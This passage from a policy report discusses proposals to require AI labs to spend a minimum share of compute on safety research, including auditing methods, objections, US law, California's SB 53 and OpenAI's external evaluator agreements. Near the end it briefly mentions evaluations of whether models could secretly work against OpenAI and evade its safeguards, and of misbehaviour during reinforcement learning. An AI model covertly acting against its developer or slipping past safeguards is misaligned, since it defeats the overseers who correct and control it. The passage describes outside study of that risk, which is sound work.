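Nobody has tried this balance between openness and usefulness, so the group would begin with a minimum of about 5% of compute reserved for safety, low enough to do little harm even if companies in effect spent all of it on capability research. Regulators would adjust the publication rules until this compute produced useful safety work without much capability progress, then raise the minimum towards 25%.

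The initial 5% would be only about a quarter more than Anthropic's estimated share in July. Anthropic would find it harder to publish nearly all the results. A lab with a smaller safety programme would have to expand it as well.

#### Moving resources only when the risk is high

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that policymakers identify in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers, developing applications, making models safer or making society more resilient.

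This avoids imposing costs on companies if the danger never appears. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve might also agree on a threshold, since those who expect slow progress wouldn't expect anyone to reach it. But Fist and colleagues don't specify the thresholds, how much compute should move or what the incentives would be, so their proposal doesn't yet set a minimum share. It also does nothing for alignment research that needs several years of work before a company reaches the threshold.

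They do suggest that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, could support that research earlier by contracting directly with frontier labs and subsidising compute for their alignment teams. They recommend a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center. Even if it spent all $84 million on subsidies, that would cover only three to six weeks of Anthropic's safety compute at the rates estimated earlier.

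#### Logging and auditing the chips

Enforcing any required share depends on an accurate count of how compute is used. Dean and Larsen propose that each company publish a report, perhaps every two weeks, on how it divides its compute, based on the job records and strict definition of capability work described earlier. The report would also estimate its own error and list any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would briefly describe about 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capability research, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked.

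The sample gives readers a reasonable chance of noticing a serious misclassification. If 10% of the compute in that category really went to capability research, the sample of 30 projects would include at least one capability project about 96% of the time, though readers would still have to recognise it from a short description.

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies are under strong pressure to get around it. Auditors depend partly on records the company creates, and must judge the purpose of work they may not fully understand. Dean and Larsen argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even under such pressure, but this is a prediction about a proposed system rather than a trial result.

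If the 6% is a share of all compute, it matters much more for checking small minimums than for checking large cuts. In their example of a slowdown, a company cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20%. An audit that was wrong by six percentage points would still detect most of that change. But it couldn't reliably show whether a company had met a 5% safety minimum, because the possible error is larger than the minimum. The AI Futures Project's publication rule helps because an auditor can count the compute behind published results without classifying every other job.

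### Objections to a required share

#### Relabelled and wasted work

A company that must meet a quota for safety research has a reason to label more of its work as safety research. Publication, random samples and strict definitions all limit this, but the company could still meet its quota with honest, published experiments that nobody needed.

A higher minimum carries a greater risk of waste. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending, 25% of its compute would cost about $190 million a week, while July's share for safety work would come to about $30 million of the same bill. Alignment research is already short of people who can supervise it, so much of the additional compute would have to go to very large experiments or automated research. A gradual increase from 5% would give labs time to train more supervisors. Donating compute to nonprofits would help only if those groups had people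 ready to use it.

Accounting rules can also discourage precautions by accident. For instance, if safety tests counted towards a lab's limit on capability research, the lab would have a reason to run fewer of them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier) proposes seven principles meant to avoid this problem, make the rules harder to game and produce consistent results across companies and countries.

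#### Losing ground to rivals

A US law wouldn't bind companies in China. The AI Futures Project estimates that American labs lead by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped improving their models. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of Chinese labs' progress comes from imitating American models and using American algorithms. The group would relax the limits if China were about to take the lead.

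These are rough estimates, and a year is short for research that may take five. Publishing safety work could also give Chinese labs useful methods, which is one reason the group would require full openness only for safety research unless there were an international agreement. On the other hand, American labs can't yet reliably protect their models from theft by foreign governments, so if they raced to build a much stronger model, China might steal it.

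#### Regulating a share instead of the risk

A lab can use 25% of its compute for safety and still release a dangerous model, while one that uses 5% may be safe because its models are weak. The AI Futures Project would prefer a limit on risk, but that doesn't guarantee safety either. Its example is a limit of 1% per month on each company's chance of causing a catastrophe. If three companies stayed exactly at that limit for 18 months, their combined risk would be about 42%, assuming the risks were independent. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

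The group's compute proposal is a partial compromise, because the government would also test the companies' models and change the required shares in response. Gan's results suggest that, between changes, a constant split chosen in advance would usually do almost as well as the best constant split.

### What laws and evaluators cover now

No American law seems to set a minimum share of compute for safety or require companies to publish how they divide their compute. Fist and colleagues found in August 2026 that companies face minimal requirements to disclose many kinds of information publicly, including these breakdowns. They want companies to publish the breakdowns voluntarily but oppose requiring it by law, preferring to limit mandatory disclosure to how companies manage risk.

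The bills before Congress that Fist and colleagues reviewed take a similar approach. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require public safety frameworks, confidential reports on the risks of models used inside the company, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover some internal models that can speed up AI research. By their account, neither bill's disclosure rules include a compute share.

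The AI Futures Project accepts that some of its proposals may need Congress, but says the US government could already make companies slow down. A reader commenting on its post disputes this, pointing out that agencies have only the powers that statutes give them and that no statute explicitly mentions compute allocation. The comment is weak legal authority, but it is consistent with the review by Fist and colleagues.

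#### Turning a promise into a legal duty

California's SB 53 could make a voluntary share enforceable. It requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and they face penalties for not following it. If a lab's framework committed 10% of its compute to alignment, the state could presumably penalise it for giving less. Dean and Larsen suggest using this law for compute reports at first, until companies have to include them in financial disclosures or a stronger regulation replaces it.

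A lab has little reason to accept that liability voluntarily. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that tracks OpenAI's legal commitments, says the company wrote a separate framework, narrower and weaker than its main safety policy, to comply with SB 53.

OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware have more legal force than its 20% pledge. The attorneys general allowed it to become a public benefit corporation in October 2025. When OpenAI's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the controlling nonprofit's board can halt a release, and the committee's chair has testified that the committee formally asked for a delay twice.

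OpenAI hasn't said publicly what counts as a safety and security decision, so it is unclear whether the committee could object to the division of compute. All of the committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has staff of its own. OpenAI must also report publicly each year on progress towards its mission, and that report would be a natural place to publish the share it devotes to safety. The campaign's list of eight topics for the first report doesn't include this.

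#### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators working inside a lab could check a compute share if they had access to the right records. In September 2026, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give such evaluators the same access as an employee. On 16 November, OpenAI signed assessment agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord.

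Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce will examine the quality of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

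None of these assessments covers how OpenAI divides its compute. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments either, and the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages or speak freely to its staff. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, and who are in a dispute with the company, called the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. But OpenAI itself acknowledges that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed.

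The agreements give independent judgement some protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. An auditor of compute shares would need similar terms and much wider access. METR can do its first assessment with the records of one training run, while a safety share depends on every chip the company uses.
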